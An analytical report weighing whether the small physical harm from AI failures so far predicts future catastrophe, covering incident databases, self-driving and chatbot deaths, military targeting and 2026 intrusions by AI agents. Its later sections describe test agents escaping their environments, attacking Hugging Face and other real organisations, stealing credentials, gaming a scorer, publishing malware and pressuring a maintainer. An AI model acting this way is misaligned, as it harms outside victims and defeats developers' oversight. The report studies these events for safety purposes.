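# Digital AI Incidents and Physical Catastrophe: What Contained Harms Say About Future Risk

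## The argument from contained harm, and what its terms mean

In 2026 AI agents, systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little human help, broke into the computers of real organisations. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, crossed the intended boundaries of their test environments and affected outside systems. One victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. Nobody has traced a death to any of these break-ins.

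Whether that should reassure anyone is a matter of dispute. Some people infer that if AI failures have done little physical damage so far, future ones will probably do little too. This inference is the argument from contained harm. The economist Tyler Cowen drew a conclusion of the kind from the Hugging Face intrusion, to judge by the rebuttal in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

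1. AI failures so far have done little physical harm.
2. Whatever kept the harm small will last.
3. A record of small harms is therefore good evidence about what future failures will do.

Conclusion: the risk of a catastrophe from AI is lower than many people feared.

The argument depends mostly on the "therefore" in premise 3, which in turn depends on premise 2. If a learner has only driven round an empty car park, an insurer could learn very little from their perfect safety record about how safely they would drive on the motorway.

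Different evidence bears on each premise. Testing Premise 1 mostly means counting the deaths, injuries and damage that people have attributed to chatbots, vehicles and robots, and finding out what the agents reached when they attacked organisations. Premise 2 is harder to test because it concerns causes. The relevant evidence includes tests of whether AI systems can work industrial controls, vehicles and robots; experiments in which people carry out an AI system's instructions, for pay or in a laboratory; and any reason to think that today's obstacles would hold against much more capable systems. Premise 3 depends on statistics, above all on whether losses from AI have a heavy tail, meaning that a few rare events account for most of the total damage. How far the conclusion should change someone's estimate of risk depends on their starting estimate. Someone who expected the first break-in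 by an agent to kill people has more reason to revise their estimate than someone who expected it to result in a stolen password.

A problem close to premise 3 comes up in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). The paper is about a treaty that would restrict the development of the most capable systems while today's systems stayed in use, and the conditions under which governments might relax it. A period without AI incidents would only weakly support relaxing the treaty, because safety under the restrictions may not show that development would stay safe without them. The same doubt arises without a treaty if something else has been restricting AI.

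### Incidents, near misses and catastrophes

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use caused harm to someone. Not every collection of incidents follows that definition. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, gives a similar one, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. The paper calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a *hazard*, a term that includes near misses.

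Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident differently. Their public archive accepts an alleged harm or near harm as an incident, and its editors do not rule on whether each allegation is true. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also treats near misses as incidents, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

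The published totals therefore differ widely. For 2025, the OECD's monitor has about 4,600 entries, counting both incidents and hazards, while the Stanford AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, has 362. Both counts are rising. The World Internet Conference reports about 2,700 entries in the monitor for 2024 and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. According to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), the Stanford count rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

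Method probably explains part of the gap. The monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Editors of the AI Incident Database work by hand and group all reports of an event under one number. By March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, a count cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026). *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) pooled 9,705 entries from these two collections and a third, AIAAIC, whose full name includes "controversies" as well as incidents. Because these totals include impersonation, false content and disputes over automated decisions, they don't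 measure physical harm, and a rise in them does not refute premise 1.

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Atherton and McGregor count it as near harm when a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. They usually leave out a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked. This rule is sensible for an archive of failures, but it makes premise 2 harder to test, because working safeguards are one candidate for the cause that will last and the archive will hold few traces of them. Even basic sorting can be difficult. In an older tagging at the AI Incident Database, 41 entries are labelled "harm caused", 15 "near miss" and 44 "unclear/unknown".

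*Contained harm* is harm limited enough in size, spread and duration that the affected town, company or country can recover. Harm can be contained in this sense even if it kills people. The opposite of contained harm resembles what Perset and Aranda call an AI disaster, an event that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources.

*Physical harm* means death, injury or damage to material things, whatever kind of system caused it. Official categories do not match this definition well. Perset and Aranda include psychological harm under health, and organisations' financial and reputational losses under harm to property. A count of "property" cases under their definition could therefore include many without material damage.

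A *catastrophe* is an event that causes more than one million deaths or more than US$100 billion in damage. These thresholds come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), who had experts rate AI risks on a five-step severity scale. "Substantial" harm means 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million, and "severe" harm runs up to a million deaths or $10 billion. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion seem to have no step. Saeri and colleagues also counted civilisation-scale intangible harms, such as a global collapse of democracy, as catastrophic, and they acknowledge that the steps for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. Grey and Segerie (2025) use a much higher threshold in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, where a risk is catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people,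 and still allows eventual recovery.

*Existential risk* is the risk of an outcome from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Grey and Segerie include extinction, permanent disempowerment by advanced AI systems and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. The World Internet Conference groups catastrophic and existential risks together. This report separates them because an obstacle that ruled out extinction could still allow a million deaths.

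Two further terms describe the conditions under which AI systems fail. *Reach* is the set of physical effects a system can bring about through the machines, accounts and people it can influence. A chatbot has some reach if its users do what it recommends. *Exposure* is how many AI systems are running, for how long and with how much reach. It is similar to distance driven in road statistics, where ten deaths over a million kilometres indicate far more danger than ten over a billion. (In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the companion website to the expert survey, "exposure" means how far a potential victim's people, operations and assets interact with AI or depend on it.) Very roughly, the expected harm in a year is the exposure multiplied by the rate of failures and the average damage per failure. A small total can come from a small value of any one of these, and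 premise 1 does not specify which.

### What "digital versus physical" runs together

People often sum up the record by calling the harms digital. The word can mean that the system that failed was software alone, rather than a robot or vehicle, or that the harm was to data and money, rather than to bodies and objects. It also tends to suggest that the harm was small. Four invented cases show that the type of system, the type of harm and its size can vary independently.

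| Invented case | Kind of system | Kind of harm | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's advice injures a user | Software | Bodily | One person |
| A household robot breaks a cup | Robot | Material | Trivial |
| An AI agent deletes a hospital's records | Software | Data, then possibly bodies | Depends on the backups |
| A fault in AI-run software halts payments across a country | Software | Financial, then possibly bodily | Large, perhaps a catastrophe |

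The chatbot is only software, but its advice puts someone in hospital. *Embodied AI* (2025), a paper on the risks of AI systems that have bodies, acknowledges that "virtual" AI can cause harm too. It also cites several reports of industrial injuries rising after AI-controlled robots were introduced. So a body gives an AI system more ways to hurt people by accident, but a system without one is not necessarily safe.

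A robot breaking a cup is physical in both senses, but almost nobody would care. It would probably not enter the AI Incident Database, whose editors leave out minor everyday problems. The size of a harm depends on how many people suffer and how badly. Grey and Segerie reproduce a grid by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that plots the scope of a harm, from one person to almost all future generations, against its severity, from barely noticeable to crushing. The harm to the injured chatbot user may be crushing, but its scope is one person.

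In the hospital case, the answer can change over time. At first the agent has damaged only data, and if the hospital has yesterday's backup, there may be no further harm. Without a backup, a nurse may give a patient a drug they are allergic to. The harm is then physical, perhaps weeks after somebody logged the event as a data loss. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes tangible from intangible harm, and would class the patient's injury as tangible and the lost files as intangible. As Krawczyk and colleagues describe it, CSET's taxonomy also requires a harmed entity, a harmful event, an implicated AI system and a direct link to that system's behaviour. On a busy ward nobody may ever establish that link, in which case the record would include the deleted files but not the patient's injury.

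The payments case is the one that causes trouble for the argument. If the halt lasts an afternoon, it is contained, and the AI Incident Database might not record it, since its editors exclude routine downtime without meaningful consequences. The OECD definition could still cover it, because some jurisdictions count the financial system as critical infrastructure, as Perset and Aranda point out. If the halt continued in a country that produces $4 trillion a year, or about $11 billion a day, and cost it a quarter of its output, the loss would pass $100 billion after a little over five weeks. Shops and pharmacies would be struggling long before then, and people would probably come to physical harm, but the economic loss alone would qualify the event as a catastrophe.

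Premise 1 concerns physical harm, but the conclusion is about catastrophe, which includes financial losses. The conclusion would not follow even if AI systems had no way to affect the material world. A defender of the argument can narrow the conclusion to catastrophes that kill, which is perhaps what most people who find the record reassuring have in mind. Otherwise the argument needs a premise about financial losses.

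### Two explanations of the record

If premise 1 is true, the physical harm has been small, and there are two rival explanations for that. Premise 2 depends on one of them being right.

The first is limited reach. AI systems have harmed only what they had access to, which for most of them was little besides files, accounts and credentials. On this account, past harms were small because access was limited. Companies are now widening that access for ordinary commercial reasons. The World Internet Conference describes AI in use in healthcare, transport, energy and finance, and a shift from producing information towards carrying out tasks. The same mistake would do more damage in a system that runs pumps or vehicles.

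The rival explanation is a lasting barrier, an obstacle to physical harm that would remain even if AI systems became far more capable and widely used. Building, growing or moving anything takes materials, equipment and time, and usually the cooperation of people who may notice that something is wrong. Greater intelligence can shorten some of these steps, but it cannot remove the need for materials. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that a superintelligent system would have to overcome many physical limits before it could "go rogue" and cause extinction, and that researchers could step in at several natural checkpoints. If that is right, wider access will bring more incidents, but most will stay small. The essay is about extinction, though, so its reasoning applies only partly to a threshold of a million deaths.

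It is hard to say whether safeguards that people install are lasting barriers. A mechanical stop on a valve works the same however capable the software becomes, so it is a lasting barrier as long as nobody removes it. Human approval of each action is a weaker case, because the company has to keep paying the approver, and the approver has to keep reading the requests, even after the system has become fast and the checking dull. Either safeguard could explain a clean record today, but a safeguard supports premise 2 only if it keeps working as capability and use grow.

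Both explanations predict a record of small harms, so the record alone is not enough to decide between them. If limited reach is the cause, the damage should grow as AI systems gain access to machines, accounts and willing helpers, whereas a lasting barrier would keep it small even then. Cases in which an AI system already had a vehicle, a machine or a trusting user within its reach are therefore especially useful evidence.

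## How much physical harm AI systems have already done

People have died in many incidents involving AI systems, but there is no official worldwide register of deaths linked to AI. The closest substitute is a search described in Tuovinen's *Death by AI*. In about spring 2025, Tuovinen searched three public incident collections for words such as "death", "kill" and "suicide", and found more than 50 fatal or near-fatal incidents involving robots, a category that includes cars and weapons. The search also found a few deaths in which the system was only software. One person sorted the incidents, and Tuovinen calls the findings tentative.

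### What the collections count

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows incidents rising to 362 in 2025, but it takes its totals from the AI Incident Database, so they don't independently confirm the database's rising trend. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

Totals also depend on what counts as the same incident. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged three collections, dropped the OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part, and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents. They first tried a looser grouping rule, which put more than 260,000 reports into a single incident. In a test, the stricter rule they adopted split 351 known incidents into 476.

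None of these totals measures injury. The best available figure for the share of incidents that involve only software comes from Paligo, a Swedish documentation company that analysed 1,406 entries in the AI Incident Database. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, Paligo found that 49% involved software with no hardware component, 15.1% involved vehicles and mobile robots, and 1.9% involved weapons. Yet the most common type of harm was physical safety, at 20%, ahead of financial loss at 16%. Paligo used keyword searches to fill gaps in the database's labels. The database also includes incidents that nearly caused harm, so the 20% is not the share of incidents in which somebody got hurt.

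Ratings from the MIT AI Incident Tracker seem to show the opposite. The tracker uses a language model to rate every entry in the same database on ten types of harm, from 1 for "negligible" to 5 for "catastrophic". In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed 1,498 rated incidents and ranked the ten types by how far their ratings lean towards the severe end. For direct harm, malicious content ranked first and physical harm seventh.

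The two results are compatible. Paligo counted the incidents with a physical label, whereas the MIT ranking depends on how ratings are spread over all 1,498 incidents, most of which have nothing to do with physical harm. The ranking would barely change if one of those incidents had killed a thousand people. The individual ratings are also rough. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated from spot checks that about a fifth of incidents may have a severity rating one or two points away from the one a human would give.

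A 2018 entry on the Boeing 737 MAX has one of the tracker's highest physical ratings, a 4. The plane's flight-control software, acting on data from a faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 passengers and crew. Many engineers would not call that software AI, because it followed fixed rules and did not learn. Whether the worst accidents in the database killed a handful of people or hundreds therefore depends partly on how AI is defined.

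*AI Harmonics* (2025) points out that the "severity" field in the OECD's monitor records the type of harm rather than its level, so the monitor doesn't show how severe the harms were.

### Cars and robots

Tuovinen found well over 30 fatal accidents involving fully or partly self-driving cars. The vast majority involved Teslas, though in many cases it was unclear whether Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance feature, was on. Some people suspect that the software is designed to switch off just before a crash so that the driver gets the blame. US reporting rules partly address this concern by requiring manufacturers to report a serious crash if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact.

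When NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, closed its main Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a part. The finding concerns both the drivers, who were supposed to be watching the road, and the design, which made it easy not to.

A death count for driver assistance is hard to turn into a death rate because the US crash reports don't include the distance driven with the system on. Teslas may dominate the reports partly because there are so many of them. Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, are easier to assess because the largest US operator, Waymo, publishes its mileage. The company's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities and reported that the driverless cars had about 85% fewer crashes causing serious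 injury or death.

That figure is good evidence about injuries but weak evidence about deaths. The US had about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2023. At that rate, we would expect about 0.7 deaths over 56.7 million miles of ordinary driving, so even zero deaths over that distance would not show that the software kills fewer people than human drivers do. A full account would also subtract the deaths that automated driving prevents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach for AI harms generally.

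Robots in factories and operating theatres contribute less to the record of AI harm than one would expect from their numbers. Tuovinen notes that conventional programs control most industrial robots and human surgeons steer surgical ones, so a large part of the robot category involves no AI. In an early AI Incident Database entry of typical scale, a machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent in 2018, and 24 workers went to hospital. The incident has a physical harm score of 2 in the MIT tracker.

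### Chatbots and the people who talk to them

A chatbot can do physical harm only through a person, so the main difficulty is establishing causation. In the best-known case, a fourteen-year-old American boy died by suicide in February 2024 after a months-long relationship with a persona on Character.AI, a companion-chatbot service. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies the case as loss of life and lists the main failure as over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design. The paper notes that pairing a harm with a failure in this way records an association, not a cause.

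In lawsuits, bereaved families allege that chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and worsened the mental health of the people who died. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several such cases, so no court ruled on whether the chatbot caused the deaths in those cases. There is little dispute that the conversations took place, but it is unproven whether the person would have lived without them. For someone already in distress, there may be no way to find out.

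The collections contain fewer cases of violence against others. A chatbot suggested to a teenage boy that he kill his parents, and another encouraged a man who later tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. Nobody died in either case, but Mengesha and colleagues found at least one murder-suicide in their search covering 2025.

The numbers from the same search are unreliable. Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots in the United States had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor returned 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles that combined many stories, three individual cases remained, with four victims. The AI Incident Database returned 12 entries for the same year, and a language model estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Almost all of that estimate came from two entries, one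 about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other about chatbot personas built to promote harm.

"Digital AI Incidents and Physical Catastrophe" also uses usage data, rather than news reports, to estimate how often chatbots respond badly to users at risk of suicide. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Scaling this to all US chatbot users gave roughly 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded badly in an estimated 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the share of bad responses fell from about 60% to about a third while their number rose by two-thirds. These figures are for conversations, not injuries, and the estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. But if a tiny fraction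 of the 4 million bad responses contributed to a death, the four victims in the news would be a serious undercount.

Software has also hurt people by giving them wrong information. Tuovinen found cases of drivers who died after following directions from navigation apps, and an anecdotal report of a family taken to hospital after relying on an AI-written guide to wild mushrooms.

### Decisions about patients and suspects

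The incident collections are least informative about medicine. Tuovinen's search found a handful of cases in which a system may have contributed to a death by allocating care badly. The systems include one for ranking patients waiting for liver transplants, one for preventing suicide among veterans, and staffing software in a care home. AI's role in several of these cases is unclear. *The Watchtower Imperative* adds the allegation that an American insurer used predictive algorithms to deny elderly patients the care they needed after leaving hospital.

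A bad medical algorithm can harm patients without causing anything that looks like an incident. PPC Land mentions a kidney function formula, used in many hospitals, that systematically underestimated the risk to Black patients. Each patient it harmed would have had kidney disease anyway, so doctors would have had no reason to alert the press. Any deaths would show up only in a statistical comparison of many patients, which few companies are set up to make. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites a finding that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for monitoring them once they are in use.

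Police work produces more visible harm, because the person acting on the software's output may be armed. In one of Tuovinen's cases, a teenager died in a police operation that involved ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire. Jiao and colleagues describe a school near Baltimore where a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a firearm, and armed officers handcuffed him. They class that case as a loss of liberty because nobody was injured, so someone searching the data for physical danger would probably miss it.

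### Military targeting

Weapons appear in under 2% of Paligo's entries, but that figure is a share of incidents, not deaths. In the AI Incident Database, a targeting system used for months of bombing may count as one entry, the same as a chatbot that invented a refund policy.

Tuovinen found roughly 15 military incidents. Several involved no AI, and in almost all the incidents a human operator decided to fire. The two possible exceptions are Russia's use of KUB-BLA drones in Ukraine and the use in Libya of Kargu-2 drones, which can attack without an operator's command. A UN panel reported in 2021 that the Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in 2020, but it did not establish that they were choosing their own targets at the time or that they killed anyone.

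The most consequential dispute concerns Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine *+972*, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that they sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army acknowledged having a database for cross-referencing intelligence, but denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts examine every target independently.

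Both sides agree that software helped organise information about people the army then killed, but they disagree about how much the officers relied on it. Even if the *+972* account is entirely right, the number of deaths due to the software is unknown, because that depends on whom the army would have bombed without it. Tuovinen notes that it is also hard to tell how much of the controversy is due to the use of AI and how much to the high rate of civilian casualties.

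It is also unclear whether these deaths belong under premise 1, which is about failures. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) classes such systems as "harm by design", because nothing has to malfunction for people to die. The software fails when it wrongly marks a civilian as a fighter, but not when a strike kills a fighter it identified correctly. An error rate of one in ten among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 such failures. It is not publicly known how many of those 3,700 people the army went on to attack.

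### Errors in both directions

Some faults in the data make the record look worse than it is. One event can generate dozens of articles, and automated collection may count several of them separately. A lawsuit filed two years after a death can look like a new death. Some entries also don't meet a strict test of causation. When CSET annotators reviewed entries in the AI Incident Database, they judged that 21 of 28 transport incidents and 59 of 82 information and communication incidents met their definition of AI harm, according to the database's *CSETv1 Charts*. About a quarter of the entries in each sector did not meet it.

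The database also misses some harm because it depends on journalists. Hoffmann warns that it over-represents incidents that are attention-grabbing or already under debate, and Stanford HAI notes a skew towards English-language media. Companies seldom report incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents against the filings that the companies involved had made to the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had disclosed fewer than 2% of them.

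Near misses are even harder to find, because journalists usually cover incidents in which someone was hurt. *The Watchtower Imperative* describes one that was reported, in which a voice assistant told a ten-year-old in 2021 to touch a coin to a live plug. We don't know how many similar suggestions parents ignored and never reported.

Even when an accident is well reported, the record may lack the detail needed to explain it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of two crashes of the same model of self-driving car, one after the car braked unexpectedly and the other after its software misread a stop sign. A database may list both as collisions with injuries, although they would need quite different fixes.

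Changes in what people report can also make AI harms look more digital over time. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents, according to the team behind the MIT tracker. As reports of deepfakes increase, car crashes make up a smaller share of the total, even if cars are no safer.

### When a loss of control must be reported

Mandatory reporting could correct some of these faults, but existing laws leave out most near misses. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Mengesha and colleagues summarise the law as covering catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events, but its text is narrower. Loss of control or theft of a model's weights (the files that contain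 everything it has learned) counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

Developers must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk". The law sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Only one type of critical incident requires no harm. In this type, a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

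California's records could include the rare losses of control that injured someone but few of those that didn't, which would make it impossible to work out how often a loss of control leads to injury. Suppose an agent leaves its test environment, breaks into another company and copies some passwords. Because nobody was hurt, the developer would have to report the event only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

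The EU's AI Act also defines incidents by the harm they cause, but it covers more kinds of harm. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), a "serious incident" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies are to report these incidents to the authorities, who do not have to publish them.

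### Whether premise 1 holds

The harm AI systems have done so far is physical as well as digital. Cars under partial software control have killed dozens of people, and programs with no body figure in suicides, police operations and decisions about who gets treatment. The argument that AI is safe because its failures stay on screens therefore starts from a false premise.

The claim that the harm per event has been small is much better supported, at least outside war. The known civilian failures mostly killed one person or a few. If the 737 MAX counts as AI, the worst case is 346 deaths across two crashes, roughly one three-thousandth of the million deaths that would make a catastrophe. Under-reporting is unlikely to overturn this, because journalists would hardly miss a single accident that killed a thousand people, even though they can easily miss a thousand separate deaths that each look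 ordinary.

The exception is harm that doesn't occur as a distinct event. If one flawed formula shortened lives in hundreds of hospitals, it would arguably be a single failure with a great many victims, but the incident collections would not reveal it. The record therefore doesn't support any confident claim about the total number of deaths.

Military use has to be judged separately, and the evidence doesn't support a firm judgment. AI-supported targeting may have contributed to thousands of deaths, or it may have changed little about whom armies killed. A defender of the argument from contained harm would do best to limit premise 1 to civilian failures. The drawback is that this excludes targeting, which is the clearest case so far of people using an AI system's output in lethal decisions.

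The evidence for even this limited premise comes mostly from older, narrower technology. Driver-assistance systems do one job, and Hoffmann finds that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capability. General-purpose agents account for very few of the deaths, and until recently few were in a position to cause any.

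## AI agents that attacked real organisations: what they reached and what it cost

Some of the general-purpose agents that broke into real organisations in 2026 had enough access to do serious damage. The biggest known case, the July intrusion into Hugging Face, is also the best documented, because the victim, the developer and a team of outside investigators have all published accounts of it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

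OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code, the "flag". The company ran them without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure the models' full ability. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

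OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The three investigators work at METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential details from their text.

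The agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

The agents attacked Hugging Face because they misunderstood how the test was scored. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the specified weakness. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, and sought Hugging Face's files to learn how it worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag it already had.

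Hugging Face explained the intrusion slightly differently, as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, in a timeline quoted by the security expert Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Both motives seem to have been present. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. These counts come from an AI model that sorted the 100 transcripts, and the investigators did not have time to check its work in detail.

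According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They also edited a private repository and drafted a change to the company's code, but the change never went live. The agents went from a single server to high-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

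The losses were relatively small. Hugging Face's timeline covers about 17,600 recovered actions. The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark, and read some records of search queries. They accessed no other customer's content. Some private material ended up in public places, including a 16-megabyte archive that an agent encrypted and stored in a public dataset. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its disclosure gives no figure for the cost.

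Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. OpenAI's agents first ran commands on its servers on Saturday 11 July, and on Monday 13 July the company locked out those that were still active. The agents had regained internet access on 8 July, but OpenAI didn't connect them with the intrusion until 20 July. Hugging Face had gone public on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's own data.

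Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes earlier warnings that OpenAI had also missed. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. A week later the agents' traffic took down the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July.

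An alert about its own systems finally led OpenAI to discover what had happened. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. But it cut off access to the research model and put its largest planned training run on hold, so the incident may well have harmed the developer more than the victim.

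### Other intrusions in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. It found three intrusions, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had instructed its Claude models to break into fictional companies and told them they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, meant that they did.

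In the most damaging case, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. The model's written reasoning shows that it recognised the system as real in all four runs, but this never led it to stop.

In a more elaborate attack, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. One of them belonged to a security company unconnected to the test, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining case, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it had identified the company as real.

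Anthropic managed to contact two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A further intrusion happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Anthropic had to scan about 481 million transcripts to find it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026) reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent sent malicious files to members of the public. Another submitted harmful code to an open-source project and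 invented online identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. In its technical paper, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), AISI says that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm.

AISI's rate is about one run in 12, while Anthropic's three intrusions involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. The rates are not fairly comparable because AISI's count includes failed attempts, while Anthropic's covers only successful break-ins. AISI also gave its agents internet access on purpose, and faulty settings in some runs led the agents to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution.

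In a case similar to Anthropic's, one of Meta's models breached an outside service after someone mistakenly gave it internet access, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026). The education consultant Furze writes in *Rogue AI* that Meta blamed Irregular, the same testing firm.

Some earlier incidents involving OpenAI's agents became public months later. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that agents made roughly 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June to share answers and ways to get around their restrictions. Independent researchers published the evidence in September. A week later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, about two months before they attacked Hugging Face, but said they had carried out only "benign tasks". The same or similar evidence led to smaller sites, including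 a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, where Fortune (2026) describes close to 30 edits.

Agents have also caused trouble in ordinary use. In August, an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The request led to what Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the country's first known autonomous AI hack. Furze explains that the gym's booking system accepted cancellations without checking who made them, and another customer lost a place on the waiting list. 80,000 Hours lists an attack on an Australian government healthcare site among the incidents that did no significant damage.

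The largest reported loss of personal data came from an attack on an Asia-Pacific government. Furze cites a *Financial Times* report that up to eight agents, built from freely available software, compromised 85 government accounts over four days and accessed more than 2,500 personnel records. The agents ran the attack without human help, but somebody presumably chose to launch it.

The Hugging Face figure counts single actions and the German wiki figure counts edits, so neither is a number of incidents. Fortune reports that agents requested one news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, which might count as one incident or none. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 separate events in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. The list is a selection, not a full count. METR picked 18 of the events from its own tests because they looked interesting,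 and it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. Anthropic's January case suggests that some are still undiscovered.

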